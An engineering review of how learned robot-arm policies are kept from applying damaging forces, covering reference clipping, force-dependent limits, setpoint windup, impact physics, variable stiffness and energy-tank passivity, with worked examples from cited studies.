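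The other evidence is that policies trained on the real arm through this controller succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of three tasks: inserting a connector into a circuit board, routing a cable into a clip, and moving an object between bins. The connector policy took 20 minutes to train. Researchers at the University of Washington used the same software to train a peg-insertion policy in 19 minutes, and it also succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials.

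Luo and colleagues call reference clipping crucial for learning tasks with contact. Their results show that a clipped controller can still do delicate assembly and that a policy acting through it can learn quickly. But they report no comparison of damage with and without clipping, such as a count of bent pins, so how much breakage it prevents is an open question.

### Slowing down when something pushes back

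Reference clipping never measures contact. Several other designs do, and change the command when they sense a force. An early example comes from Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, who trained a Sawyer arm to push a flexible nylon clip into a rigid housing. Their policy chose a velocity five times a second. A controller running at 1,000 Hz adjusted it according to the external force:

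u_control = k_a u_agent + k_f f_applied

Here u_agent is the policy's velocity command, f_applied is the external force, and the constants k_a and k_f set the sensitivity to each. When the nylon clip pushes back against the housing, f_applied has the opposite sign to the command and reduces the speed.

Suppose k_a is 1, k_f is 0.005 m/s per newton, and the policy commands 0.05 m/s towards the housing. The hand slows to 0.03 m/s at 4 N of resistance, stops at 10 N, and backs away above 10 N, so the pressing force settles at about 10 N. If the policy commanded twice the speed, the force would settle at 20 N, so this design limits force only if something else limits the commanded speed.

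Vecerik and colleagues also limited how quickly the arm could speed up, but still let the policy stop it quickly. They describe the result as physically safe, though they report no force measurements.

### A force limit that shrinks on contact

SHaRe-RL aims to avoid the slowness of a fixed clip by letting the robot use large forces in free space but only small ones in contact. Stranghöner and colleagues tested this on a UR3e, a small industrial arm with a force sensor in its wrist, by having it insert electrical connectors with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance.

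The policy sets target velocities ten times a second. A 500 Hz impedance loop converts them into force commands, and the software caps the force along each axis before the command reaches the robot's own force controller. The cap depends on the force that the sensor measures:

F_lim = F_max [α_min + (1 − α_min) exp(−|F_meas| / θ)]

With no contact, F_meas is zero and the limit equals F_max, which Stranghöner and colleagues set to 30 N. As the measured force rises, the exponential shrinks and the limit falls towards α_min F_max at a rate set by the constant θ. They chose the constants so that the limit and the measured force would both settle at 5 N.

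For example, suppose α_min is 0.15, θ is 1.27 N, and the controller tries to press with 20 N throughout. On first contact the limit is still 30 N, so the hand presses with 20 N. The sensor measures this force, and the limit drops to 4.5 N. When the measured force falls to 4.5 N, the limit rises to 5.2 N. It then falls to 4.9 N and soon settles at 5 N.

With a badly chosen curve, the force would never settle. If α_min is zero and θ is 2.79 N, the equation still balances at 5 N, but this equilibrium is unstable. A measured force of 20 N would cut the limit almost to zero, the near-zero force would then restore the limit almost to 30 N, and the hand would strike the surface repeatedly. To prevent this, the curve must be shallow enough at the settling point that an error in the force produces a smaller error in the next limit.

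Stranghöner and colleagues say the limit provably bounds the contact force, but their proof assumes that the force measured at each step equals the force commanded at the previous step. This is reasonable when the hand is pressing steadily against a rigid surface, but wrong when a moving hand has just hit one, because the arm's momentum adds to the commanded force.

They also tested the limit on the real robot by commanding 20 N against a rigid stop. Over 20 trials, the force settled to within 1 N of the 5 N target after 0.3 seconds on average, then held with a standard deviation of 0.37 N. This is good evidence that the limit works during steady pressing, but it doesn't support their further conclusion that the limit reduces impact energy, because settling time doesn't measure the peak force that came before it.

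They compared their limit with a HIL-SERL-style clip while a person steered the robot to record demonstrations. With the shrinking limit, every attempt succeeded, in 4.5 seconds on average. With the fixed clip, 90% succeeded, in 5.2 seconds on average, and the failed attempts ran out of time. The direction of the difference fits the arithmetic above, since a fixed clip also restricts the arm's force in free space. The comparison covers only speed and success, so it doesn't show which limit makes contact gentler.

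### Dropping the part of a motion that presses

*Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) lets a general-purpose vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text, control a robot arm without any robot-specific training. The model needs seconds for each decision, but contact can change within tens of milliseconds. The model therefore commands a displacement and a duration, and separate software manages the force during the motion.

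That software divides the displacement into equal steps, one every 20 milliseconds on a Franka arm and every 50 milliseconds on a Rokae arm. Before each step, it reads the external force on the hand. If the total force has reached 50 N, it abandons the command and cancels any others in the queue. Otherwise, it compares the force along each axis with a soft limit, 10 N by default. If the force exceeds that limit and the step would press further into the contact, the software deletes the step's component along that axis. It leaves the other components unchanged and does not make up the deleted motion later.

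Suppose the model commands 30 mm sideways and 30 mm down over 3 seconds on the Franka arm, and the hand touches a table partway. Each of the 150 steps lowers the setpoint by 0.2 mm, which adds 0.2 N after contact at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m. After about 50 steps in contact, the force passes 10 N and the software starts removing the downward part of the command. The sideways part continues, so the hand slides along the table while pressing with about 10 N, as wiping and writing require. A fixed clip would also let the hand slide, but here the model can set a new pressing force for each phase of the task.

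In Shan and colleagues' tests, the Rokae arm inserted connectors of 15 types in 136 of 150 trials. The median peak force for each connector type averaged 20 N across the 15 types. That is twice the default soft limit, partly because the model may raise the limit when a connector needs a firm push.

In simulation, removing both the soft force limit and the compliant controller made the arm follow its commands stiffly. The average peak force on four contact tasks rose from 9.7 to 28.6 N, and successful insertions fell from eight in ten to none. Of these studies, this comes closest to a comparison with and without protection, but it can't separate the effect of the force limit from that of the compliant controller. The simulated force figures also include only forces lasting at least 0.2 seconds, which excludes brief impacts.

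### Measuring force or doing without

Luo and colleagues gave two reasons for avoiding force sensors. The sensors can be noisy and hard to calibrate, and even with a good reading, it is not obvious how the robot should move to stay within a force threshold and still be able to learn. The later systems largely resolve the second problem. Shrinking the limit and deleting the pressing component are simple, fixed rules, and Stranghöner and colleagues trained a policy under one of them in three hours.

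Sensor quality still matters, because a force limit allows 3 N too much if the sensor reads 3 N too low. Shan and colleagues' software resets the sensor's zero point while the arm is still and touching nothing, and they warn that inaccurate estimates can mislead the model. Extra hardware is not always necessary, since on the Franka arm they used the force that the robot estimates from its own joint torques.

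Reference clipping needs only the hand's measured pose and a known stiffness, so it has fewer ways to fail. But it bounds the force the controller tries to apply, and the real contact force can differ. If the software underestimates the weight of a held tool by 200 grams, the hand presses down with an extra 2 N, and clipping cannot correct for it. Clipping also bounds the force only at the hand. A joint torque that gives 5 N at a hand half a metre away gives 25 N against something 10 cm from the joint. A wrist sensor does not help in that case, because it cannot detect contact with the upper arm.

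For slow work with light parts, reference clipping alone seems more sensible because it is simple and barely reduces the speed the task needs. A limit based on measured force is worth the added complexity when the robot has to move quickly between gentle contacts. Engineers can also use both, with a looser clip that still limits force if the sensor fails.

### The first blow

All these methods control how hard the robot keeps pushing. A moving arm also carries kinetic energy, and whatever it hits has to absorb that energy. Treat the surface as a spring of stiffness k, and the hand as a mass m arriving at speed v. The mass includes the part of the arm that moves with the hand. At the deepest point x of the contact, all the kinetic energy has gone into compressing the surface:

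½ m v² = ½ k x²

Solving for x and multiplying by k gives the peak force:

F_peak ≈ v √(m k)

For 5 kg arriving at 0.25 m/s on a surface of 50,000 N/m, the impact force is 0.25 × √250,000 = 125 N. The formula does not include the controller's stiffness k_p. With the damping used earlier, a clip that lets the hand move at 0.25 m/s would limit the steady force to 15 N, so the impact force is about eight times the spring bound.

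The formula is approximate because it ignores damping, bending in the arm and any push from the motors during the impact. The table gives results for the same 5 kg on softer and harder surfaces. The speeds are the cap that Shan and colleagues set on their Franka arm, the top speed under a 5 N clip, and the faster approach just described.

| Surface stiffness (N/m) | Time to peak (ms) | Peak at 0.025 m/s (N) | Peak at 0.083 m/s (N) | Peak at 0.25 m/s (N) |
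|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 4 | 13 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 13 | 42 | 125 |
| 500,000 | 5 | 40 | 132 | 395 |

Sensing a contact after it begins does little to reduce the peak force. On the 50,000 N/m surface, the force peaks 16 milliseconds after first touch, so a system that reads the force every 20 milliseconds can miss the whole rise. A faster controller would detect the contact in time but has little force available for braking. Even 30 N of reverse force, applied from the moment of contact, would remove less than 40% of the hand's momentum before the peak.

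Reference clipping reduces impacts indirectly if it slows the hand, as the 0.083 m/s column shows. The low speed cap in Contact Harness probably softens the first touch more than its force check does. Halving the approach speed halves the peak force. For a softer fingertip to have the same effect, it has to cut the stiffness at the point of contact to a quarter.

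## How can a policy produce large forces without breaking its action limits?

Under impedance control, a robot normally presses on a surface by placing its setpoint beneath the surface, so a policy for wiping a board or seating a connector must command positions the hand cannot reach. Engineers can't simply forbid those commands, even though those commands can also push hard enough to cause damage.

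Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DexForce*, compute these setpoints deliberately. A person guides the fingers of a robot hand through a task, such as unscrewing a nut, while sensors record the contact force f at each fingertip. The recorded fingertip position x_o does not show how hard the person pressed, because a fingertip on a hard surface is in the same place at 1 N as at 5 N. The policy therefore learns to output a different target:

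x_f = x_o + k_f f

With k_f set to 0.0045 metres per newton, a 2 N push puts the target 9 mm inside the object. The controller has a stiffness of 310 N/m, so it pulls the finger toward that target with 2.8 N. The extra 0.8 N presumably makes up for friction in the finger. Policies trained on these targets succeeded in 76% of trials on average across six tasks on the real hand, while policies trained on the recorded positions almost always failed.

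### When pressing becomes an exploit

In reinforcement learning, an exploit is behaviour that earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. A policy can do this by applying unintended force while keeping every action within its limits. Suppose the reward depends only on how deep a peg goes into a hole. If pushing at 40 N gets the peg in sooner than searching gently for the hole, the learning algorithm will favour the harder push.

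A policy may also press hard because the camera gave the wrong position for the hole, or because the policy is still acting almost at random. Better sensing or more training may remove these errors, whereas more training tends to strengthen an exploit.

Policies can also exploit simulators, because simulated parts can sink slightly into each other. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) warn of this in *IndustReal*, where they trained simulated arms to insert pegs. They discarded attempts in which the parts overlapped by more than 1 mm, and reduced the reward for the rest according to the overlap. With both measures, 85 to 88% of insertions succeeded, depending on how much overlap they allowed when counting successes. With one measure or neither, at most 40% did. A policy that relied on pushing a peg through a simulated wall would presumably push hard against a real one.

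### Twenty small steps into a wall

Suppose a policy commands a 5 mm move towards a wall ten times a second and continues for two seconds after contact. If the controller adds each action to the previous setpoint, the setpoint ends up 20 × 5 mm = 10 cm inside the wall. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the hand presses with 100 N, even though no action exceeds 5 mm. If the controller adds the same actions to the measured pose instead, the setpoint is never more than 5 mm ahead of the hand, and the force is 5 N.

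Tang and colleagues derive the general form. Leaving out damping, the force after a series of actions a is

F = k_p (x_0 + Σa − x)

where x_0 is the starting setpoint and x is the measured position. While the wall holds x fixed, every further action adds k_p a to the force.

Removing the force by backing out at 5 mm per action takes another two seconds, and the hand keeps pressing throughout. If the obstacle gives way first, the spring releases ½ × 1,000 × 0.1² = 5 joules, enough to accelerate a 5 kg mass to 1.4 m/s if nothing damps the motion. With actions measured from the actual pose, the stored energy is 1/400 as large.

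Control engineers call this windup. *Physical AI* describes the classical version, in which a controller that sums its error over time keeps summing while the actuator is at its limit, then overshoots badly once the actuator can respond again.

Accumulation is popular because it overcomes friction. If friction resists the hand with 6 N, a 5 mm step from the measured pose produces only 5 N and the hand never moves. With accumulation, the second step raises the force to 10 N and the hand moves. On a real Franka arm, Tang and colleagues' accumulating policy stopped about 2 mm from its target, while the arm's own controller stopped 4.45 mm away. *PolicyIK* (2026), a method for positioning arms to within a millimetre, also accumulates actions, because otherwise the arm sags whenever the actions relax.

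Tang and colleagues remedy windup with reference clipping applied at the policy's rate. After each update, they cap the gap between the setpoint and the measured pose. In this example, a 10 mm cap would limit the spring force to 10 N, which is still enough to overcome the friction.

*PolicyIK* gives the policy the gap between the setpoint and the measured pose as an input. Once actions accumulate, the same measured pose and action can lead to different motions, depending on where the setpoint already is. With this input, the policy can learn to respond to the force it is building up, but nothing in the input limits that force.

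A third option is to make the learned command absolute. In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026), the policy can shift a scripted path by at most 0.5 mm along each axis, and repeating the same action does not increase the shift.

### Tightening the spring

Some policies also choose the controller's stiffness, which gives them a second way to raise the force. With the setpoint held 2 cm inside a surface, raising the stiffness from 200 to 2,000 N/m raises the force from 4 to 40 N.

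*Learning Robotic Manipulation Skills Using an Adaptive Force-Impedance Action Space* (Ulmer, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2021) reports high forces from policies that chose their own stiffness in a simulated wiping task. The task required more than 15 N to remove a mark and penalised forces above 60 N. These policies incurred the penalty in more than 75% of training episodes, compared with 12% when the paper's proposed fast rule set the stiffness instead. The rule raises stiffness while the hand is off its path and otherwise lets it fall.

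Letting the policy command a force directly did not solve the problem. Ulmer and colleagues report that the arm was so stiff on contact that the force controller could not hold the commanded force.

These results show that adjustable stiffness can be dangerous, but they are weak evidence of an exploit, because the policies lost reward by pressing too hard and never learned to wipe well. Ulmer and colleagues also caution that the penalty figures depend heavily on how well the policies learned. Their own rule might fail in a similar way, since it stiffens the arm in response to errors and a setpoint held inside a wall creates a lasting error.

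The direct remedy is to limit the range of the stiffness and how fast it can change. He and Deng's controller moves any requested gain into a range set for the task, and crossing the full range takes about a tenth of a second. The range is narrow, from 1,400 to 1,700 in the controller's own units, and in calibration trials, raising the gain from the bottom to the top increased the 95th percentile of peak force by only 1.3 N. A policy with a tenfold range of stiffness would have far more scope to produce large forces.

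### Pressing in several directions

Force limits, like clips applied to each axis separately, can allow a larger force on a diagonal. He and Deng limit only the force along the peg's axis, although their hole is tilted by 17 degrees and they note that such insertions generate substantial sideways forces. A peg that presses with 6 N along its axis and 15 N sideways satisfies a 6.5 N limit, yet the total force is about 16 N. A controller can avoid this by limiting the magnitude of the total force, or by scaling down the whole gap between hand and setpoint instead of clipping each component, with a separate limit for torques in either case.

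Two arms can also press against each other through an object. The forces on the object cancel, so it stays still however hard the arms squeeze. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Nguyen, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested this on a humanoid robot lifting a rigid 1 kg box. A script commanded each palm to a point between 7.5 and 17.5 cm inside the box. With a conventional controller, the gap between commanded and actual joint angles grew with depth, and at 17.5 cm the arms vibrated strongly and the lift failed.

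To fix this, they add a learned layer, which they call a reflex, between the commands and the joint controller. It moves the joint targets back towards the surface of the box. With the reflex, the robot lifted the box at all five depths, and in simulation the force at the palms stayed at or below 2 N. The robot had no force sensors, so the forces on the real box are unknown.

### Repeated taps

Force checks often ignore brief spikes, because a single high reading may be sensor noise. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ends a trial only after three consecutive readings above 30 N. This rule can miss repeated short blows. The 125 N impact in the earlier example lasts about 30 milliseconds. If the software checks the force 20 times a second, each blow gives at most one high reading, so the hand could hammer a stuck part indefinitely. At 1,000 checks a second, the first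 blow would end the trial.

Penalties can also underprice a blow. *FORGE*, a training method for assembly by Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), subtracts reward in proportion to the excess force:

penalty = β · max(0, |F| − F_th)

F_th is the force threshold and β sets the weight. With a threshold of 7.5 N, one step at 57.5 N receives the same penalty as ten steps at 12.5 N, though the single blow is more likely to crack something. He and Deng square the excess over the threshold, which would make the penalty for the blow ten times the total for the ten milder steps. Engineers can also record the highest force between checks and cap the approach speed. None of these studies reports a policy that learned to get around a limit by tapping.

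### The clip as a constant push

Reference clipping limits the spring force, but it also makes the maximum force easy to sustain. *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (2026) writes the controller that *FORGE* uses as

W = K_p · clip(p_d − p, ±δ) − K_d v

W is the commanded force, p_d the target position, p the fingertip position, v the fingertip velocity and δ the clip limit. If the policy holds its action at the edge of the allowed range, the target can stay more than δ from the fingertip. The clip then returns δ wherever the fingertip is, so the spring force stays at K_p δ.

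An ordinary spring pulls less as the hand advances. A 1,000 N/m spring stretched by 2 cm pulls with 20 N, but with only 10 N after the hand has moved 1 cm. A clipped spring with a 20 N cap can keep pulling with 20 N as the hand moves, so the force on a part may not drop when the part starts to bend. This matters because trained policies often choose actions at the limits of their range.

Noseworthy and colleagues show how much of the permitted force their policies use on a real Franka arm. They trained the policies in simulation, with stiffness and clip settings whose maximum permitted force ranged from 6.4 to 20 N, then tested them on the arm with an 8 mm peg and a small nut. The table gives results from 45 trials per task for each kind of policy, with forces averaged over trials.

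| Policy | Peg success | Peg mean force (N) | Peg peak force (N) | Nut success | Nut mean force (N) | Nut peak force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FORGE* | 84% | 5.5 | 12.8 | 69% | 7.8 | 14.5 |
| *FORGE* without the force penalty, same stiffness | 71% | 10.7 | 16.6 | nut always slipped | – | – |
| No force sensing, penalty or varied dynamics | 64% | 11.8 | 17.9 | 40% | 10.5 | 17.3 |
| *IndustReal* | 82% | 9.5 | 21.2 | 36% | 12.6 | 22.3 |

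Removing the force penalty nearly doubled the average force on the peg at the same stiffness, and the nut slipped out of the gripper every time. The published results don't show whether the policies held their actions at the limit.

The *IndustReal* policies, which accumulate their setpoints, had the highest peak forces, even though the researchers had set them up to command maximum forces similar to those of the other policies. Accumulation may have contributed, but these policies also lacked force sensing.

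No single cap on K_p δ suits every task, so engineers cannot simply lower it until even a constant push is harmless. A snap-fit buckle in the same study needed 15 N to close, while small parts can slip at forces much lower than the roughly 40 N that earlier methods used as a threshold. Noseworthy and colleagues therefore give the policy the threshold as an input and vary it during training, so engineers can change it later without retraining.

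In the buckle test, the force threshold started at 7.5 N and rose by 5 N after each attempt in which the policy did not report success. In nine of ten trials, the buckle closed on the third attempt, at a threshold of 17.5 N. In the other trial, it closed at 12.5 N, so the policy must have pressed harder than the threshold, which means the penalty does not replace clipping.

### Policies that do not know the limit

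In simulation, He and Deng trained some policies with the force limit as an input and others without it, using the same reward. An insertion counted as compliant only if the axial force never exceeded the limit. At 6.5 N, the tightest limit in the training range, 36.9% of attempts were compliant when the policy received the limit, compared with 3.1% when it didn't. Both kinds of policy still finished the insertion.

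The informed policies moved the peg forward more slowly when the limit was lower. The uninformed ones advanced at almost the same rate whatever the limit. Averaging obscures this difference. Over the main set of tests, the compliant success rates were 85.8% and 82.4%, and the gap is not statistically significant. A policy can look safe on average because most of the limits in the test are loose.

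Even the informed policies failed in most attempts at 6.5 N. At 5.5 N, below the training range, none of their attempts was compliant, although most still completed the insertion. If parts cracked at 5.5 N, a success rate based on insertion alone would count many broken parts as successes.

A policy that is given a force limit may still exceed it if it gets no force readings. Nguyen, Kim and Lee trained a policy to insert a 12 mm peg and gave it a threshold of 10 N, but no force readings. Its actions came from a bounded distribution, so none could leave the allowed range. On a real arm with a conventional controller and a clearance of 0.02 mm, the estimated force still reached 73.9 N in the worst trial. A policy trained on top of the reflex layer had a worst peak of 40 N and completed more insertions.

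This looks more like a mismatch than an exploit. The policies had trained on clearances of 1 and 3 mm, and nearly all the failed trials on the real arm ended with the peg jammed inside the hole. Noseworthy and colleagues' results also suggest that force sensing helps. When they varied the controller's stiffness on the real arm, policies with force readings kept contact forces low at every setting, while policies without them often exceeded the threshold at higher stiffness.

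### Large forces without a reward

Policies that copy demonstrations can also press too hard, even though they have no reward to exploit. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested three vision-language-action models, large pretrained policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. With a 30 N force cutoff, the models had an average success rate of 9.86% on eight simulated tasks, such as opening drawers and inserting a plug. These models command positions without accounting for force.

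The researchers then added a second AI model that looks at the scene and sets the stiffness about once or twice a second. A 1,000 Hz controller multiplies that stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1, using a lower factor when the measured force is high. The average success rate rose to 17.29%. The researchers say force violations often ended the original models' trials, but don't report how many failures these violations caused.

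Lowering stiffness does not cap the force by itself, so this remedy also needs a limit on the gap between the hand and its setpoint. On a real arm, the system wiped a whiteboard and pushed a 3 kg box without exceeding its force limit, but the experiments did not include a comparison without the added controller.

### How often has this happened on real robots?

In two of these studies, learned policies on real hardware used excessive force within their action limits: Noseworthy and colleagues' comparison policies, and the peg insertion by Nguyen, Kim and Lee. The squeezed box also involved real hardware, but its commands came from a script. Only Noseworthy and colleagues' case comes close to an exploit, because removing the force penalty from the reward was enough to raise the force.

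The problems with adjustable stiffness, unknown force limits and the 30 N cutoff come from simulation. The 100 N accumulation case, the diagonal push, the repeated taps and the action held at its bound are inferences from the controllers' equations and the rules for checking force. Tang and colleagues warn about windup but report no measured case. The lack of one is weak reassurance, because few studies measure contact force and engineers who expect windup usually prevent it before training starts.

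## Can a policy change stiffness without making the robot unstable?

A policy can vary stiffness safely if the controller limits how fast the stiffness rises or how much energy the changes add. Without such a limit, the changes can make an arm swing wider and wider even when nothing touches it. Many policies run without one and remain stable. For instance, Bogdanovic and colleagues saw no instability within the stiffness range they had checked, but that range may not be safe for a different arm or a heavier tool.

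### Where the extra energy comes from

A spring of stiffness k stretched by a distance x̃ stores ½kx̃² of energy. If the hand is 5 cm from its setpoint and the stiffness is 200 N/m, the spring stores 0.25 J. If the policy then raises the stiffness to 1,000 N/m, the stored energy jumps by

½ × (1,000 − 200) × 0.05² = 1 J

although the hand has not moved. The motors supply this energy as the spring pulls the hand in. One joule is enough to bring a 5 kg mass from rest to about 0.6 m/s.

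Repeated changes can do more harm. Suppose the policy sets 1,000 N/m whenever the hand moves towards the setpoint and 200 N/m whenever it moves away. The stiff spring speeds the hand up, and the soft spring takes more distance to stop it. Without damping, each swing goes about 2.2 (√5) times as far as the one before. With a 5 kg hand, a 1 cm swing grows to 25 cm in about 1.4 seconds. A policy that acts ten times a second is fast enough to cause this.

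Damping works against the growth. To see how much is needed, take motion along one axis with a fixed setpoint, mass m, damping d, velocity v and external force F. The total energy is

S = ½mv² + ½kx̃²

Its rate of change is mv·(dv/dt) + kx̃v + ½k̇x̃², where k̇ is the rate at which the stiffness changes. The law of motion is m·(dv/dt) = F − kx̃ − dv. Substituting it cancels the spring terms and leaves

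dS/dt = Fv − dv² + ½k̇x̃²

Fv is the power the surroundings put in, and dv² is the power the damper removes. The last term, which becomes ½x̃ᵀK̇x̃ in several dimensions, is the power added by changing the stiffness. This term is positive when the stiffness rises and negative when it falls, so softening a stretched spring never adds energy.

If the controller spreads the rise from 200 to 1,000 N/m over 0.1 seconds, the last term is 10 W. A damper of 60 N·s/m removes 10 W only if the hand is moving at 0.41 m/s. If the hand is pressed against a wall and not moving, the damper removes no energy, and the full 1 J added during the rise stays in the spring until the hand can move.

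### What passivity guarantees

Passivity is the property that a system never gives out more energy than it has stored or received. For a robot with stored energy S, Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, give the condition in this form:

S(t) − S(0) ≤ ∫ F·v dt

The integral is the energy that the surroundings have put in through the hand. With constant stiffness and a fixed setpoint, an impedance controller satisfies the condition because dS/dt is Fv − dv², which never exceeds Fv, but the controller can violate the condition if its stiffness rises.

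A controller can be stable on its own but unstable in contact. Hogan's lecture notes, *Interaction Stability*, give the example of a controller that moves a mass by adding up its position error over time. It works until the mass is coupled to a second mass, which can cause growing oscillations. Hogan's remedy is to make the robot behave like a passive physical system.

A passive robot remains stable when it touches any passive object, such as a table, a door or a spring, even if the engineer has no model of the object. Conversely, for any robot that is not passive, some passive environment would destabilise it. Califano and colleagues explain that these results led many researchers to treat passivity as compulsory. They are less sure that it is, because the robot may never meet such an environment, and some tasks, such as walking, need a continual supply of energy.

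People can push, so they are not passive objects. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* that contact with an active partner is still stable if the robot dissipates at least as much energy as the partner generates.

Most learned policies break the condition even at constant stiffness, because they move the setpoint. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) makes this point about setpoint updates in general. At 1,000 N/m, moving the setpoint from the hand's position to a point 5 cm away stores 1.25 J, which is more than the stiffness change stores in the example above.

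### Limiting how fast stiffness may rise

Kronander and Billard (2016), in *Stability Considerations for Variable Impedance Control*, derived a condition that involves only the stiffness, the damping and their rates of change. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Variable Impedance Skills from Demonstrations with Passivity Guarantee*, restate it as

K̇ + αḊ − 2αK ⪯ 0

where the symbol ⪯ 0 means that the matrix on the left is not positive in any direction. The constant α may be at most the smallest damping in any direction, at any time, divided by the largest mass in any direction. Along a single axis with constant damping, the condition becomes

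k̇ ≤ 2(d/m)k

With a damping of 60 N·s/m and a mass of 5 kg, the stiffness may rise at a rate of up to 24 times its current value per second. Going from 200 to 1,000 N/m then takes at least 0.07 seconds, which hardly restricts a policy that acts ten times a second. With a damping of 5 N·s/m, the same change takes at least 0.8 seconds, and an instant jump fails the test at any damping.

An engineer can check a planned stiffness profile against this condition before the robot moves. A learned policy chooses its stiffness while the robot moves, so there is no profile to check in advance, but the controller can apply the same inequality on every tick as a limit on how fast stiffness changes. The condition guarantees that errors don't grow when no outside force acts on the hand, which is a different guarantee from passivity at the point of contact.

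The rule is also stricter than necessary. It doesn't depend on the hand's position, so it forbids a sudden rise in stiffness even when the hand is at its setpoint, where stiffening would add no energy. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues propose a looser version that leaves out the damping's rate of change. In a simulation of a 10 kg mass, an oscillating stiffness profile broke Kronander and Billard's condition but satisfied the looser one, and the energy function used in the new proof fell throughout. They also estimated stiffness from a human demonstration and used it to make a Franka arm massage a silicone dummy.

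### How an energy tank works

An energy tank allows fast stiffening as long as there is energy to spare. It is a number in the controller's software that records how much energy the controller may still give the arm. Califano and colleagues and Zanella and colleagues describe the basic version:

1. **State and stored energy.** The software keeps a variable x_t and defines the stored energy as T = ½x_t². The engineer chooses the starting value.
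2. **Power flow.** If the policy's command amounts to joint torques w and the joints turn at velocities q̇, the motors deliver a power of wᵀq̇. The software deducts it from the tank, so Ṫ = −wᵀq̇. When the motors brake the arm, this power is negative and the tank fills.
3. **Threshold.** While T is above a small value ε, the command passes unchanged.
4. **Empty tank.** Once T falls to ε, the software replaces the command with zero torque. In Califano and colleagues' version, commands that refill the tank, such as braking, still pass.

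All the energy that the motors give the arm comes from the tank, so the combined energy of the arm and tank can rise only if the surroundings supply it. This holds for any command, including the output of a neural network that nobody can analyse.

In other energy tanks, only changes to the spring and damper settings draw energy. *PaCo-VLA* (2026) uses one of these tanks with a vision-language-action policy. On each update, the software adds the energy that the damper has dissipated to the tank. It then calculates how much energy the proposed change would require and applies the largest fraction of that change that the tank can supply.

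If a tank of this kind holds 0.6 J in the 1 J example and has a threshold of 0.1 J, only 0.5 J is available. The software therefore applies half the change, and the stiffness rises to 600 N/m. If the hand then moves towards the setpoint at 0.1 m/s, a damper of 60 N·s/m returns 0.6 J to the tank every second. The remaining increase also takes less energy as the spring shortens. At 2 cm from the setpoint, the last 400 N/m needs only 0.08 J, which the tank can supply.

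A basic tank that deducts all work from its stored energy behaves differently. Suppose it starts with 1 J and the stiffness has already jumped to 1,000 N/m. The spring would deliver 1.25 J on the way to the setpoint, so, ignoring damping, the tank empties when the hand is still 2.2 cm short. The motors then stop pushing, but the hand coasts on at 0.63 m/s.

Tanks can also cause problems in practice. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) tested one with a 1 J cap on a system that a person helps to steer. The tank could hold energy while the robot stood still and then release it in a single time step, which made the force jump. The system produced 0.036 J more energy than passivity allows at start-up and 1.17 J more in an impact test. The paper's proposed method instead limits how far the spring can stretch, and it exceeded the passivity limit by 0.002 J at start-up.

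### A full tank blocks nothing

An energy tank passes every command unchanged until it runs low. A tank that starts with 100 J makes the robot formally passive, but it would let the controller accelerate a 5 kg hand to 6.3 m/s. Zanella and colleagues therefore call a carelessly filled tank little more than a trick for proving passivity. Califano and colleagues add that the basic design does not prevent the controller from releasing all the stored energy instantly, and that refilling the tank during the task makes this worse.

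One solution is to fill the tank with only slightly more energy than the task needs. Zanella and colleagues estimate this amount by running the trained policy many times and recording the highest consumption. An empty tank then also signals that the task has departed from its normal course. *An Optimization Approach for a Robust and Flexible Control in Collaborative Applications* (2021) describes a controller that, when energy runs short, calculates the closest passive approximation to the desired motion given what is left in the tank, instead of cutting the command to zero.

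However, a task-based energy budget can still allow fast motion. Lifting a 1 kg object by half a metre takes about 5 J, which is also enough to accelerate a 5 kg hand from rest to 1.4 m/s.

Limiting power as well as energy deals with this. If the controller's spring is limited to 0.5 W and a 60 N·s/m damper stays fully active, a hand starting from rest cannot exceed 0.09 m/s, because at that speed the damper removes energy as fast as the spring supplies it. The 1 kg lift would take about ten seconds. Califano and colleagues describe several designs with such virtual valves, including one that uses a spike in power as a sign that the robot has lost contact. Other designs cap the energy the tank can store.

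These replies work, but the engineer has to choose the energy budget and power limit for each task, and those limits provide more of the protection than passivity does. Califano and colleagues raise a related question about controllers that first limit energy for safety and then use a tank to restore the passivity that the safety rule has broken. They ask why an action that was already safe should be made passive, and they would rather use tanks to monitor energy and power.

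### Learning with a tank

Zanella and colleagues tested energy tanks in simulation, both on a finished policy and during training. For the finished policy, they used one that others had trained to open a door with a Franka arm, and added a tank without retraining. They set the tank's energy budget to the most the policy had used in any of 100 undisturbed attempts, then applied an external force strong enough to disrupt the task. The policy's energy use kept climbing without the tank but stopped at the budget with it. They don't report how often the door opened, so the tank's effect on task success is unclear.

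The researchers tested training on a motorised pendulum that had to swing up and balance, with five runs for each method. An attempt ended if the tank emptied. Policies trained with the tank learned more slowly but reached the same final reward and accuracy as those trained without it, which used up to almost 50 times as much energy during training. The researchers also had to keep the reward from going negative, because a policy that lost points on every step could have gained by draining the tank to end the attempt early.

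Variable stiffness matters most during contact, and *SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) studied it there without an energy tank. A Franka arm had to push a peg through a maze by touch alone. Each action moved the setpoint by up to 3 cm along each of two axes and set two stiffness values between 300 and 1,000 N/m. A second network, the safety critic, estimated the risk of each action, and a separate recovery policy replaced any action whose risk was too high.

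In simulation, this combination balanced safety and task success better than versions with a fixed stiffness or without the recovery policy, and it also worked on a real arm without further training. It does not guarantee stability, because the critic's estimates can be wrong. Even then, the narrow action range limits how much energy a change in stiffness can add. At a stretch of 3 cm along one axis, going from the lowest stiffness to the highest adds 0.3 J.

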